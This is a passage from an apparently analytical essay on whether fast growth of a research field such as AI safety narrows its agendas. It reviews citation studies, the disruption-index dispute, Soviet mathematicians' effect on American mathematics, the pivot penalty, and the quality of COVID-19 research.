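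To illustrate the argument about reputation, suppose an unusual project has a one in ten chance of a discovery worth 50 points to the person who runs it, and a one in a hundred chance of a scandal that takes one point from every member of the field. The expected gain is 5 points, however large the field is. The expected total loss is 1.5 points in a field of 150 and 10 points in a field of 1,000. The larger field therefore has a reason to stop a project that the smaller one would allow.

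This works only if the members share the blame but not the benefit. If the discovery also helps everyone, gains and losses both grow with the field, and the field's size no longer matters. It is also unclear who would intervene. Each member expects to lose only a hundredth of a point, whatever the field's size, so few would bother. A funder or another gatekeeper who cared about the whole field's reputation might intervene instead.

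### What the models predict for a field that doubles quickly

These models all compare small groups with large ones, and none includes a growth rate. They also leave out any effect of competition on how carefully people work, which models of selection for weak methods do address. But a sudden influx is easy to add to the worked example's field of 68 people on A and 32 on B. If 100 newcomers arrived within a year, and everyone could see the odds and switch freely, the field would settle at 134 on A and 66 on B, about as diverse as before.

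Now suppose all the newcomers join A, because most of the mentors are there. The field has 168 people on A and 32 on B, and its effective number of agendas falls from 1.8 to 1.4. Each person on B now expects two and a half times as much credit as each person on A, so people on A have a reason to switch to B, and 34 would have to switch to restore the balance. But learning a new approach takes time. If another 200 newcomers join A before anyone has switched, the field becomes narrower still. Fast growth can therefore narrow a field for a while even if a larger field would eventually be more diverse.

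| Argument | Effect of doubling on the range of agendas | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of credit | Wider, while untried approaches remain | People start new agendas when the old ones become crowded |
| Critical mass | Narrower if the minimum size rises with the field, otherwise wider | Whole groups start new agendas, and individuals seldom do |
| Widely shared results | Weaker agendas may disappear sooner | Fields that share results faster drop approaches sooner and revive more of them later |
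| Landscape exploration | Wider, but less than twice as wide | Topics multiply more slowly than researchers |
| Limited attention | No change once there are three to six positions | The effective number stays flat as the field grows |
| Shared reputation | Narrower | Unusual projects meet more resistance in larger fields |

Publication records could test the predictions about topics and group size, once researchers define what counts as a separate agenda. A rise in the number of topics would fit both the credit model and the landscape model. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know why people moved, for example whether they left the most crowded agendas first. Records from before and after a boom could also separate the effects of growth rate from those of size. If rapid growth narrowed the range of agendas, the range should recover within a few years of growth slowing, whereas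 a limit on attention would keep it narrow for as long as the field stayed large.

The other predictions are harder to check. Judging whether a field dropped a good approach too early requires knowing which approach was right, and in alignment nobody knows that yet. Projects that people abandoned for fear of embarrassing colleagues leave no publications, so evidence about them would have to come from interviews or rejected grant applications.

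## Do large fields stop taking up new ideas?

The largest study of this question suggests that large fields do stop taking up new ideas, judging by what researchers cite. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations between them. They treated the 241 subjects in Web of Science, a commercial citation database, as fields and measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year. The larger the field, the more its researchers cited the same few works, and the less the list of those works changed.

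### The argument from limited attention

Chu and Evans had two reasons to expect this. One is that reviewers and readers with too many papers to read judge each new idea by how it relates to work they already know, rather than on its merits. Authors learn to present their papers as extensions of famous ones, and they avoid ideas that are hard to present that way.

The other reason is that new ideas compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall one at a time and the pile settles between them, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile. But when sand pours down, many small slides interfere with one another and no grain moves the whole pile. A new paper normally becomes known gradually too, as a few people cite it and their readers then find and cite it. If too many papers arrive at once, none spreads very far.

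This argument is about size, although it includes a point about speed. A field that publishes 100,000 papers every year but has stopped growing would have the same problem.

From these arguments Chu and Evans derived six predictions, and the citation data agreed with all of them.

| Prediction for larger fields | Result |
|---|---|
| The most-cited papers take a larger share of new citations | In electrical engineering, the top 1% took 8.6% of citations at 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% at 100,000 |
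| The list of most-cited papers changes less | The correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000 |
| A new paper is less likely ever to enter the canon | The chance of ever reaching the top 0.1% fell as fields grew |
| Papers that enter the canon don't rise gradually | The median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years at 1,000 papers a year and less than one year at 100,000 |
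| Fewer papers disrupt earlier work | 49% did at 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000 |
| Fewer papers are highly disruptive | 8.8% were at 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% at 10,000 and 0.6% at 100,000 |

In the second row, a correlation of 1 would mean that the 50 papers kept the same order, and 0 would mean that one year's order was unrelated to the next year's. The top papers stay in place because they keep being cited. In the largest fields, the top 1 per cent received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside that group received about 17 per cent fewer. The fourth row is perhaps the most worrying for an unknown researcher, because a paper that becomes famous within a year cannot have spread from one reference list to the next and must have had wide attention from the start.

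Some of these changes would appear even if researchers always chose their citations the same way. In a small field, a leading paper might receive 20 citations a year, and chance alone moves that number by four or five, which is enough to reshuffle the ranking. In a large field, the leading paper might receive 2,000, and chance moves that number by only about 2 per cent. The ranking will therefore be steadier, and fewer papers will reach the top by luck for a single year, which is enough to count as entering the canon.

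The citation shares have a similar weakness. When electrical engineering published 10,000 papers a year, the less-cited half still received 43.7 per cent of the citations. Shares that equal are hard to get unless most of the papers counted received exactly one citation that year. As typical counts rose above one, the gaps between papers could widen. It is unclear how much of the overall pattern comes from such effects, but they all make large fields look more rigid than small ones.

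### Size or age?

Fields usually grow as they age, so age rather than size could explain the results. A young field might try many directions, settle on a canon of works that prove fruitful, and grow because of them. Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out directly, but they doubt that any field's first canon could guide it well for many decades.

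They tried to separate the effects of field size and the passage of time by comparing each field with itself in different years. With the calendar year held constant, publishing ten times as many papers raised the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09. Each passing year raised it by 0.006, so a tenfold increase in size had about the same effect as 15 years. The comparison is possible because size and year don't always rise together. In biochemistry and molecular biology, for example, the correlation between them was only 0.32, and years with more papers still had steadier rankings.

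In the table, the correlation rises by about 0.25 for every tenfold increase in size, but nearly two-thirds of that apparent effect disappears once Chu and Evans allow for the year and for lasting differences between fields. How much the remaining effect matters compared with ageing depends on how fast a field grows. At 4 per cent a year, the rate for science as a whole, a field takes 59 years to become ten times larger. Over that time, ageing would add 0.35 to the correlation and size only 0.09. A field that doubles every 11 months, as AI safety papers did at the main machine learning conferences, would grow tenfold in three years, so size would still add 0.09 but ageing only 0.02. However, AI safety in 2025 was still smaller than the smallest fields in the table.

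Search engines and online journals also changed how everyone found papers during the same decades, so differences between calendar years reflect more than a field's age.

To check whether the change came from newcomers with conventional habits, Chu and Evans also followed individual authors in electrical engineering, the largest field in their data. When the field published ten times as many papers, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1 per cent of papers. The field's size when an author first published mattered far less than its current size. This is evidence against blaming newcomers for a field's conformity, since established authors changed too.

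### What happens when a field grows faster?

Chu and Evans measured the size of fields, so their results don't show whether fast growth itself does any harm. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues looked at growth rates in 16 disciplines, using papers published from 1980 to 2019 (*The Gerontocratization of Science*, 2024). The slowest-growing discipline, molecular physics, grew by about 0.4 per cent a year, and the fastest, biochemical engineering, by about 15 per cent.

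In every discipline, citations became more unequal, and the list of the 50 most cited papers changed less from year to year. Houssard and colleagues also found that the "elite" papers, which together receive 80 per cent of a year's citations, became a smaller share of the literature. In almost every discipline, the average age of these papers rose by nearly five years over the period.

Inequality rose more in the disciplines that grew faster. Across all 16 disciplines, when the total number of citations rises a hundredfold, the number of different papers cited rises only about 38-fold, and this increase tends to be smaller in faster-growing disciplines. With only 16 disciplines, though, a few unusual ones could produce these correlations.

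To isolate the effect of growth, Houssard and colleagues simulated a literature in which nothing else changes. The simulation has two urns, as in a lottery. One holds papers that already have citations, and each of these papers has as many tickets as it has citations. The other holds uncited papers, with one ticket each. Every year, the following happens:

1. New papers appear, each with ten references to fill.
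2. For each reference, the new paper draws from the cited urn with probability 0.8 and from the uncited urn with probability 0.2.
3. Papers that have just received their first citation move to the cited urn, and every citation adds a ticket.
4. The new papers enter the uncited urn, and papers that nobody has cited within two years drop out for good.

At the start, 200 papers have one to three citations each, about 400 in total, and another 100 papers have none. In the first year, 150 new papers make 1,500 citations, about 1,200 to the cited papers and 300 to the uncited ones. Each existing citation leads to three more, so a paper that began with one now has four, and one that began with three has 12. The uncited papers receive three citations each on average, and only about five receive none.

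Houssard and colleagues ran this simulation at growth rates from zero to about 65 per cent a year. Faster growth produced more inequality and a steadier list of top papers. They argue that when too many new papers enter the uncited urn, each receives too few citations to compete with the most-cited papers.

The second year of the simulation doesn't support this. The uncited urn now holds the 150 papers from the first year and a few earlier ones. If the field isn't growing, 150 new papers give the uncited papers 300 citations, about two each. If the field is growing by 65 per cent, 247 new papers give them about 495 citations, a little over three each. A larger intake means more competition for citations, but the new papers cite existing work before they compete with it. Highly cited papers gain in the same proportion. A paper with 12 citations can expect about 7.6 more without growth and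 12.5 more with it.

The real data are consistent with this. Papers in all the disciplines came to receive more citations in their first two years, and fewer received none, although longer reference lists probably contributed.

Something else must keep the list of top papers stable in the simulation, and chance may again be the explanation. Suppose the simulation runs until there are about 5,000 papers, which takes 31 years without growth and six years with 65 per cent annual growth. Either way, a paper that began with three citations now has about 170. In the following year, papers in the static field make 1,500 citations, about four of them to this paper. Papers in the growing field make about 30,000, about 93 of them to this paper. Random variation easily changes the order of papers that receive about four citations each in a year, but not of papers that receive about 93. Inequality may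 rise for a different reason, such as the large share of papers in a growing field that are too new to have collected many citations.

The simulation also leaves out quality by giving every uncited paper the same chance of being noticed. So it can show that a canon may last without being especially good, but not that growth buries good ideas. Houssard and colleagues say they have not measured how much of the real change comes from growth. They also found that researchers had become slightly less likely to cite previously uncited papers, so citation habits changed as well.

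### What a stable canon might mean

A paper can stay at the top of the citation rankings for reasons that have little to do with stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure how much protein a sample contains. It has been the field's most-cited paper every year since 1982. Researchers usually cite it just to say how they did the measurement. Chu and Evans mention this example and accept that it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

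A field's central theories, such as the basic equations of physics, might stay the same because they are right. Citation counts don't show whether researchers have found good foundations or have stopped looking for better ones. Chu and Evans suspect the latter, partly because other research suggests that similar scientific gains now take far more money and effort. But that would also happen if the easier discoveries came first.

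The definition of a field also matters. A subject that publishes 100,000 papers a year contains many of the small circles of researchers that Price called invisible colleges. A new idea could transform one of them without reaching the top 0.1 per cent of papers in electrical engineering. Chu and Evans reply that their subjects correspond to real departments and journals, which decide what students read and who gets promoted. This is a fair point about careers, but new ideas may still spread mostly within specialties. Better evidence would come from an event that weakens a field's established figures without changing its size, such as the death of a leading scientist.

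### The dispute over the disruption index

The last two results in Chu and Evans's table depend on the disruption index, a citation score that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the works it built on. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, write the formula in a form equivalent to this:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

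F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the work itself. The score runs from −1 to 1. If ten papers cite only the work, five cite both, and 35 cite only its references, the score is (10 − 5)/50, or 0.1.

Suppose that 50 more papers cite the old references. The score drops to 0.05, although nobody has changed their mind about the new work. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that scores should fall as literatures expand and reference lists lengthen, because the denominator can keep growing while the numerator is limited. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) re-examined both the decline over time and the supposed link with team size, and reported discrepancies.

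This affects Chu and Evans's two results differently. The share of papers with a score above zero depends only on whether F is larger than B, so extra citations to the old references cannot change it. Longer reference lists can still change it, because a later paper that cites more works is more likely to cite both the original paper and its references. The share of highly disruptive papers also depends on R, which tends to be larger in larger fields, and this makes that result weaker evidence.

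The index became widely known in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science was becoming less disruptive. They found that the average score had fallen by around 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. Curry and Waltman (2026) note in *Disruption eruption* that a Trump administration policy paper on American research cites the result.

Holst and colleagues attribute most of this decline to databases getting better at recording references. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must both be zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In Web of Science, 972,161 papers, or 4.3 per cent, had a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the published charts, but they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in papers' scores almost vanished.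 They also inspected 100 papers that had no references in SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 had references in the original document.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when those papers are excluded. Using the critics' own database and exclusions, they found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. It included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss, which have no references. Of the 100 papers the critics had inspected, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

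The reply suggests that missing references are a smaller problem in Web of Science than in SciSciNet, but it doesn't show that the remaining decline is large. Most scores are close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper past many others and look big in percentiles. By Park and colleagues' figures, the average score is 0.040. The 4.3 per cent of papers with a perfect score of 1 would contribute 0.043 to that average on their own, so the other papers must average about zero.

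*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critics had softened their claim by then. Their 2024 title called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title, as Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) gives it, says that artefacts "can partially drive" it. Curry and Waltman report that the argument has continued since. Park and colleagues were not allowed to share their Web of Science data, so outsiders cannot easily check who is right.

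Other results based on the index may be just as fragile. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined a finding that review articles are less disruptive than the papers they review. Leaving out the papers with no listed references, which were under 2.5 per cent of the total, reversed the result. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index as a measure of innovation.

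Even if the index measures something real, it isn't clear evidence against fast growth. Park and colleagues cite several studies in which disruption rose in young or quickly changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. Chu and Evans's first four results don't use the index, so problems with it don't affect them.

### Evidence from the text of papers

Researchers can also study a field's range through the topics of its papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, did this for AI preprints posted up to August 2020. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, and kept 557 after discarding those that were too general or too hard to interpret. They used several measures of how diverse the topics were. The simplest measure is closely related to the effective number of agendas, though these topics are much narrower than agendas.

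By most of Klinger and colleagues' measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. The field kept growing, and 60 per cent of the AI papers in the data appeared after 2018. The results were similar when they drew the same number of papers from each year, though some versions of the analysis showed a decline. The word "narrowing" in the paper's title is still stronger than the main result, which is a plateau.

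Collins's limit on attention would predict a plateau in diversity, but so would Kitcher's credit model, in which diversity stops rising once every worthwhile approach has some researchers. The success of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, could also explain both the field's growth and the plateau, since it attracted many people to the field and gave them less reason to work on anything else.

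Klinger and colleagues also found that organisations that published more covered a wider range of topics, and they saw signs that individual organisations were broadening over time. The diversity of the whole field can still stay flat if everyone expands into the same topics. In samples of equal size, papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest, but some of the narrowest organisations for their size were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford. Prestigious organisations seem to resemble each other, which is a problem for Woods's hope that hundreds of separate organisations would pursue different ideas.

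Rapid growth can also come from a tool that spreads across many fields. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. The researchers used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that had used AI methods. They used another model to represent each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with AI and 1,000 without, and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the centre. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers.

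Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Scientists therefore had good reason to adopt AI, even if their work became more alike. AI papers were most common in topics with plenty of data. Papers that built on the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on related problems without much discussion.

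The study shows that AI papers cover slightly less ground than an equal number of other papers. Part of the difference may arise because papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so they would probably look more alike than a random sample even if they addressed equally varied questions. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so the study does not show that science as a whole covers less ground than it did before.

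Hao and colleagues also tested whether breadth matters by dividing the papers into 252 subfields and comparing each one's range of topics with its average citations and disruption scores. The correlations were below 0.1 in almost every case. They take this as reassurance that a wide range of topics doesn't harm a subfield, but the broader subfields also did no better. Averages may miss the benefit of breadth, however. An unlikely approach is mainly useful on the rare occasion when the popular one fails, and one such success would barely change the average of a subfield with thousands of papers.

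## What happens when many newcomers arrive at once?

Fields usually grow for a reason, such as a breakthrough or new funding, and that reason may change the research as much as the growth does. To separate the two effects, economists look for natural experiments, outside events that change one group but not a comparable one. The collapse of the Soviet Union was one for mathematics, because hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States for reasons that had little to do with American research.

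### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For decades the Soviet authorities opened mathematicians' letters to and from foreign colleagues and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians therefore developed different specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 times as many papers as Americans on integral equations, but only 6% as many on statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet system to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind.

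After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They increased the number of American mathematicians by only about 1 per cent, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with seven for the Americans who were already there. Their share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12 per cent in the ten fields most typical of Soviet mathematics, but stayed below 4 per cent in the ten most typically American fields.

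Some American mathematicians benefited at once from contact with Soviet mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, and a Soviet visitor helped him. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990.

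In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran asked whether benefits like this outweighed the extra competition. They measured how closely the mix of fields in each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix, using a correlation where 1 meant an identical mix and 0 meant no relation. They then compared each person's output before and after 1992, adjusting for career stage and changes that affected everyone. If new ideas mattered most, the Americans whose work overlapped with the émigrés' should have gained the most.

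Those Americans fared worse instead. The table groups American mathematicians by how much their work overlapped with Soviet work, and compares the number of papers they published each year with the number expected from their earlier careers.

| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
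| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The quarter of American researchers most exposed to the émigrés published about a fifth less than expected, and wrote about a fifth fewer papers that reached the top 10 per cent by citations. The least exposed quarter wrote about as many of these top papers as before. So did exposed Americans who co-authored with an émigré, but they may have been unusual to begin with, since émigrés could choose whom to work with.

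Borjas and Doran's larger figure, a fall in output of around a third, compares someone whose work matched the Soviet mix exactly with someone whose work was unrelated to it. Hardly anyone was close to an exact match. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63. The average supervisor of doctoral students had a correlation of 0.09, which by the same estimate implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over 17 years.

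The émigrés' own papers made up for part of the American shortfall, leaving the total close enough to the expected number that chance could explain the difference. A second calculation, covering 1992 to 2008, put the total slightly above the expected number, but chance could explain that too. The country had gained several hundred excellent mathematicians and was publishing about as much mathematics as it would have without them. The papers may have been slightly better on average, because citations rose a little, but that increase was not statistically significant either.

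The expected figures are rough. The least exposed quarter published 39 per cent more than expected, although the émigrés should hardly have affected them. If the method predicted too little output for everyone, the exposed group lost more than the table shows. If something else raised the least exposed group's output, the émigrés did not cause all of the difference between the groups. To check whether trends in particular fields could explain the losses, Borjas and Doran allowed for good and bad years in each field, and they still found losses.

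### Why the total hardly grew

Departments that train PhD students employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. The number fell in the highest-ranked departments. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. An émigré who found work was therefore likely to take a job that would otherwise have gone to an American. That American might leave for Wall Street, or might still do some research but with more teaching and fewer colleagues to talk to.

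Young mathematicians lost the most. An American mathematician whose work fully overlapped with Soviet mathematics became about 50 per cent more likely to stop publishing in any given year, and most of this effect came from people in the first ten years of their careers. Younger mathematicians were also about ten percentage points more likely to change institution if their department had hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move. Those who left such departments usually went to institutions that published far less. The losses were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s, since few people who drop out of research come back.

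Competition for journal space seems to have mattered as well. Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home could now publish abroad, so they competed with Americans without taking American jobs. Borjas and Doran compared countries to separate competition for jobs from competition for journal space. Israel received 122 émigrés, equal to 12 per cent of its mathematicians, while Japan received seven and China none. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, exposed researchers lost more where more émigrés had arrived, after adjusting for the émigrés' quality, and where local mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world. This sample is small, and the same two factors explained much less of the variation across a wider group of 26 countries.

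This case matters to the dispute about alignment because the number of research jobs in American mathematics stayed roughly fixed. Woods argued that more people means more attempts, but here the number of attempts depended mostly on the number of jobs. If funders create a job for every newcomer, this kind of crowding should be much weaker. It could still occur if researchers compete for something that money cannot easily buy, such as the attention of leading figures. Borjas and Doran suspected that limited attention was part of the problem, because new research gets absorbed only if leading figures spend time on it, but they did not measure it.

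### Who changed topic?

In Kitcher's model, some researchers leave an approach once it becomes crowded. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found something similar among American mathematicians. They called the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". They sorted mathematicians who had entered research before 1992 by the field of their first paper.

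Before the influx, American mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers on American-style topics. By 2005 this had risen to about half. After Borjas and Doran adjusted for experience and lasting differences between people, the increase was about 12 percentage points compared with mathematicians who had started in American-style fields. That second group had written about a fifth of their papers on Soviet-style topics in the 1980s, and the share stayed flat or fell slightly after the émigrés arrived with new ideas.

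New entrants avoided the crowded fields too. Of the mathematicians who began publishing before 1992, 32 per cent wrote their first paper on a Soviet-style topic, compared with 25 per cent of those who began later.

Immigration explains only part of the American shift. Mathematicians in the rest of the world also moved out of Soviet-style fields, by about nine percentage points. Other countries had received émigrés as well, though fewer for their size, and everyone faced more competition from Soviet papers. Assuming that the new ideas affected all countries equally, Borjas and Doran attribute about 7.5 points of the American shift to the émigrés' arrival.

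This is some of the best evidence that researchers spread out when a topic becomes crowded, and it counts against the idea that newcomers always make a field narrower. But the mathematicians moved to existing fields, so it does not show that crowding leads people to invent new ones. The adjustment was also slow, as the number of people trying an American-style topic for the first time rose sharply only about five years after the influx. A field that doubles every three years, as technical AI safety has, more than triples in five years, so new arrivals could fill the popular agendas faster than people leave them.

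Switching fields took longer after the influx. The average time for a mathematician from a Soviet-style field to produce a first American-style paper rose from 2.3 years to 5.1. Moves in the opposite direction also slowed, from 2.2 years to 3.4, and after adjusting for differences between people and periods the extra delay was about a year. One possible reason is that many people were trying to enter the same new fields at once.

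The most prolific 1 per cent of Soviet-style mathematicians mostly stayed where they were. By one of the two measures, people who probably had tenure were also less likely to leave. Perhaps the best mathematicians gained enough from their new colleagues to make staying worthwhile, but less established people gained little and faced the same competition. In alignment, the commenter complained that newcomers burdened the top researchers in particular. The top mathematicians seem to have coped best, but their new colleagues were experts who had something to teach them.

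### What changing topic costs

Researchers in other fields also pay a price for moving. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and what happened to the impact of their papers. They did this for millions of papers, using the journals in each paper's reference list as a description of its topic. Their measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the journals that a new paper cites and those that its author cited before:

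pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a lists how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and b does the same for the new paper. If a chemist's earlier references were split equally between journals X and Y, and the new paper's are split equally between Y and Z, the pivot is 0.5. It would be 1 if the new paper cited only Z, and 0 if its references were again split equally between X and Y.

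Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. In 2020, 7.4 per cent of papers with the smallest pivots reached that level, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

Scientists may change topic because their old work was going badly, so the move itself may not be why their later papers are weaker. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at scientists who had relied on research that was later retracted, because the retraction gave them an outside reason to move. These scientists moved further than similar colleagues did, and the impact of their work fell.

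The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, objected that the rewards of changing topic may take longer to arrive, that journals' preferences may have changed over time, and that journals are an imperfect substitute for fields. The last objection could matter a good deal, because a biologist who keeps the same question but adopts a statistical method might cite many new journals and appear to have moved a long way. The reviewer also thought the study had not looked closely enough at the benefits of changing topic. A scientist who brings a useful method to a new field may help other people there even if the first paper is poorly cited.

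### When outsiders replace a star

Outsiders seem to do much better when they enter a subfield that has just lost its leading figure. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger when they died.

The study defined a star scientist's subfields by starting with each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. An algorithm then found other papers on the same subject by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords. It ignored citations and co-authorship, so a paper could belong to the subfield even if its authors had never cited or worked with the star. The subfields were small, with about 76 papers each when the star died. One was built around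 a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields whose stars had died with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. They matched the groups on details such as the journal and year of the original paper, its citations and the star's age. Activity in both groups had changed in similar ways until the deaths.

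After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated this increase at 8.6 per cent on average. Most of it came from people who had been working on something else, not from rivals already in the subfield. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

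The stars had seldom blocked outsiders directly. Only about three of the 452 stars sat on a panel that reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Most of the new entry followed the deaths of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to put outsiders off. After a star died, outsiders were less likely to enter if the star's collaborators were close-knit or controlled access to grants and journals.

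The outsiders in the star study did well despite the pivot penalty. They chose when to enter and which subfields to enter, and many may already have had a promising idea. Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who changed topic, including people with no particular reason to think they would succeed. Newcomers may therefore do better when they arrive with an idea of their own than when they are looking for a place in a popular field.

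The findings support Woods's suggestion that newcomers to alignment were deferring to established researchers. They also complicate the commenter's wish to protect the people with the best chance of a breakthrough, because a leading researcher may produce excellent work and still discourage others from trying something different. However, the study does not show that a field is better off without its stars. It did not measure what they had contributed while alive, and the outsiders' extra work in one subfield may have come at the expense of another. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and alignment in 2022 had few subfields and few potential outsiders.

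### The rush into COVID-19 research

The largest sudden influx in recent science came in 2020. John Ioannidis and colleagues counted about 210,000 publications on COVID-19 up to August 2021, written by about 720,000 different authors (*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, 2021). They divided science into 174 subfields and found that specialists from every one had published on the disease. In 109 subfields, at least one in ten of the most influential active researchers had done so.

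Many of these people were working far from their usual subjects. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who wrote COVID-19 papers had made unusually large pivots. Their papers received many citations, as one would expect during a pandemic, but papers by researchers who had moved furthest did less well than papers by those whose earlier work was closer to the subject.

Citations are a poor guide to quality when everyone is reading about the same disease, so research methods are a more useful measure. *Following the science?* (Quinn et al., 2021) compared papers that four leading medical journals published in the first months of the pandemic. Reviewers rated each paper's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design had distorted the result. A third of the 54 COVID-19 papers had a low risk, compared with about three-quarters of the 111 papers on other subjects. The gap remained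 after adjusting for study type and journal.

*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung et al., 2021) found the same thing in a larger sample. It compared 686 clinical papers on COVID-19 with earlier papers from the same journals. The COVID-19 papers scored lower on quality for every type of study. Journals had accepted them after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier papers.

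Those 13 days make it difficult to blame the newcomers. Authors and reviewers were in a hurry, as they are in races between rival teams, and specialists might have produced hasty work too. Careful trials are also hard to run in hospitals full of patients, and editors may have accepted weak evidence because doctors had nothing better. Both comparisons show that work done during the rush was weaker, but neither separated infectious disease specialists from people new to the subject, so they don't show how much of the weakness came from inexperience.

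### Experts, outsiders and trainees

Most people who join alignment research are at an early stage of their careers, so these cases are only partly comparable.

| Case | Who arrived | Room for them |
|---|---|---|
| American mathematics | Experts in the same subjects | Jobs hardly increased |
| Subfields that lost a star | Scientists from other fields | A leading figure had gone |
| COVID-19 research | Everyone from specialists to beginners | Journals accepted papers much faster |
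| Technical AI safety | Mostly junior people who need mentors | Staff roughly doubled in three years |

Unlike most trainees, the Soviet émigrés were older than average and could supervise students as soon as they arrived. Students with a Soviet supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, although they may have been stronger to begin with. But only about 3 per cent of doctoral students after 1992 had such a supervisor, and students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style topics did worse than such students had before. Borjas and Doran estimate that the losses exceeded the gains. This suggests that adding senior people to alignment research can help those they train without helping everyone, particularly if the number of jobs stays the same.

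The number of jobs in technical AI safety has grown so far, which makes newcomers unlikely to have pushed out established researchers in the way the émigrés did. The closer parallel is among applicants to fellowships such as MATS, which have far more applicants than places, so a strong newcomer often takes a place from another newcomer. Programmes for experienced people, such as Anthropic's residency for professors and senior engineers, could have an effect more like that of the Soviet émigrés. If the number of jobs stopped growing while senior people kept arriving, recent graduates of the fellowships would probably lose out.

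The pivot penalty applies only to these experienced entrants, because someone who has never published has no earlier work to compare with. A physicist who moves into alignment has to learn a new literature and loses some of the advantage of knowing the old one. A student gives up less but also has less to contribute at first.

COVID-19 research is the closest match to technical AI safety in how inexperienced its researchers were. About half of its authors had published fewer than five full papers in their careers, and many of them were probably students or doctors with little research training. But its whole literature appeared within about 20 months, much faster than technical AI safety has grown. Slower growth leaves more time to teach people before their work has to be useful.

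## Can reviewing, mentoring and discussion keep up?

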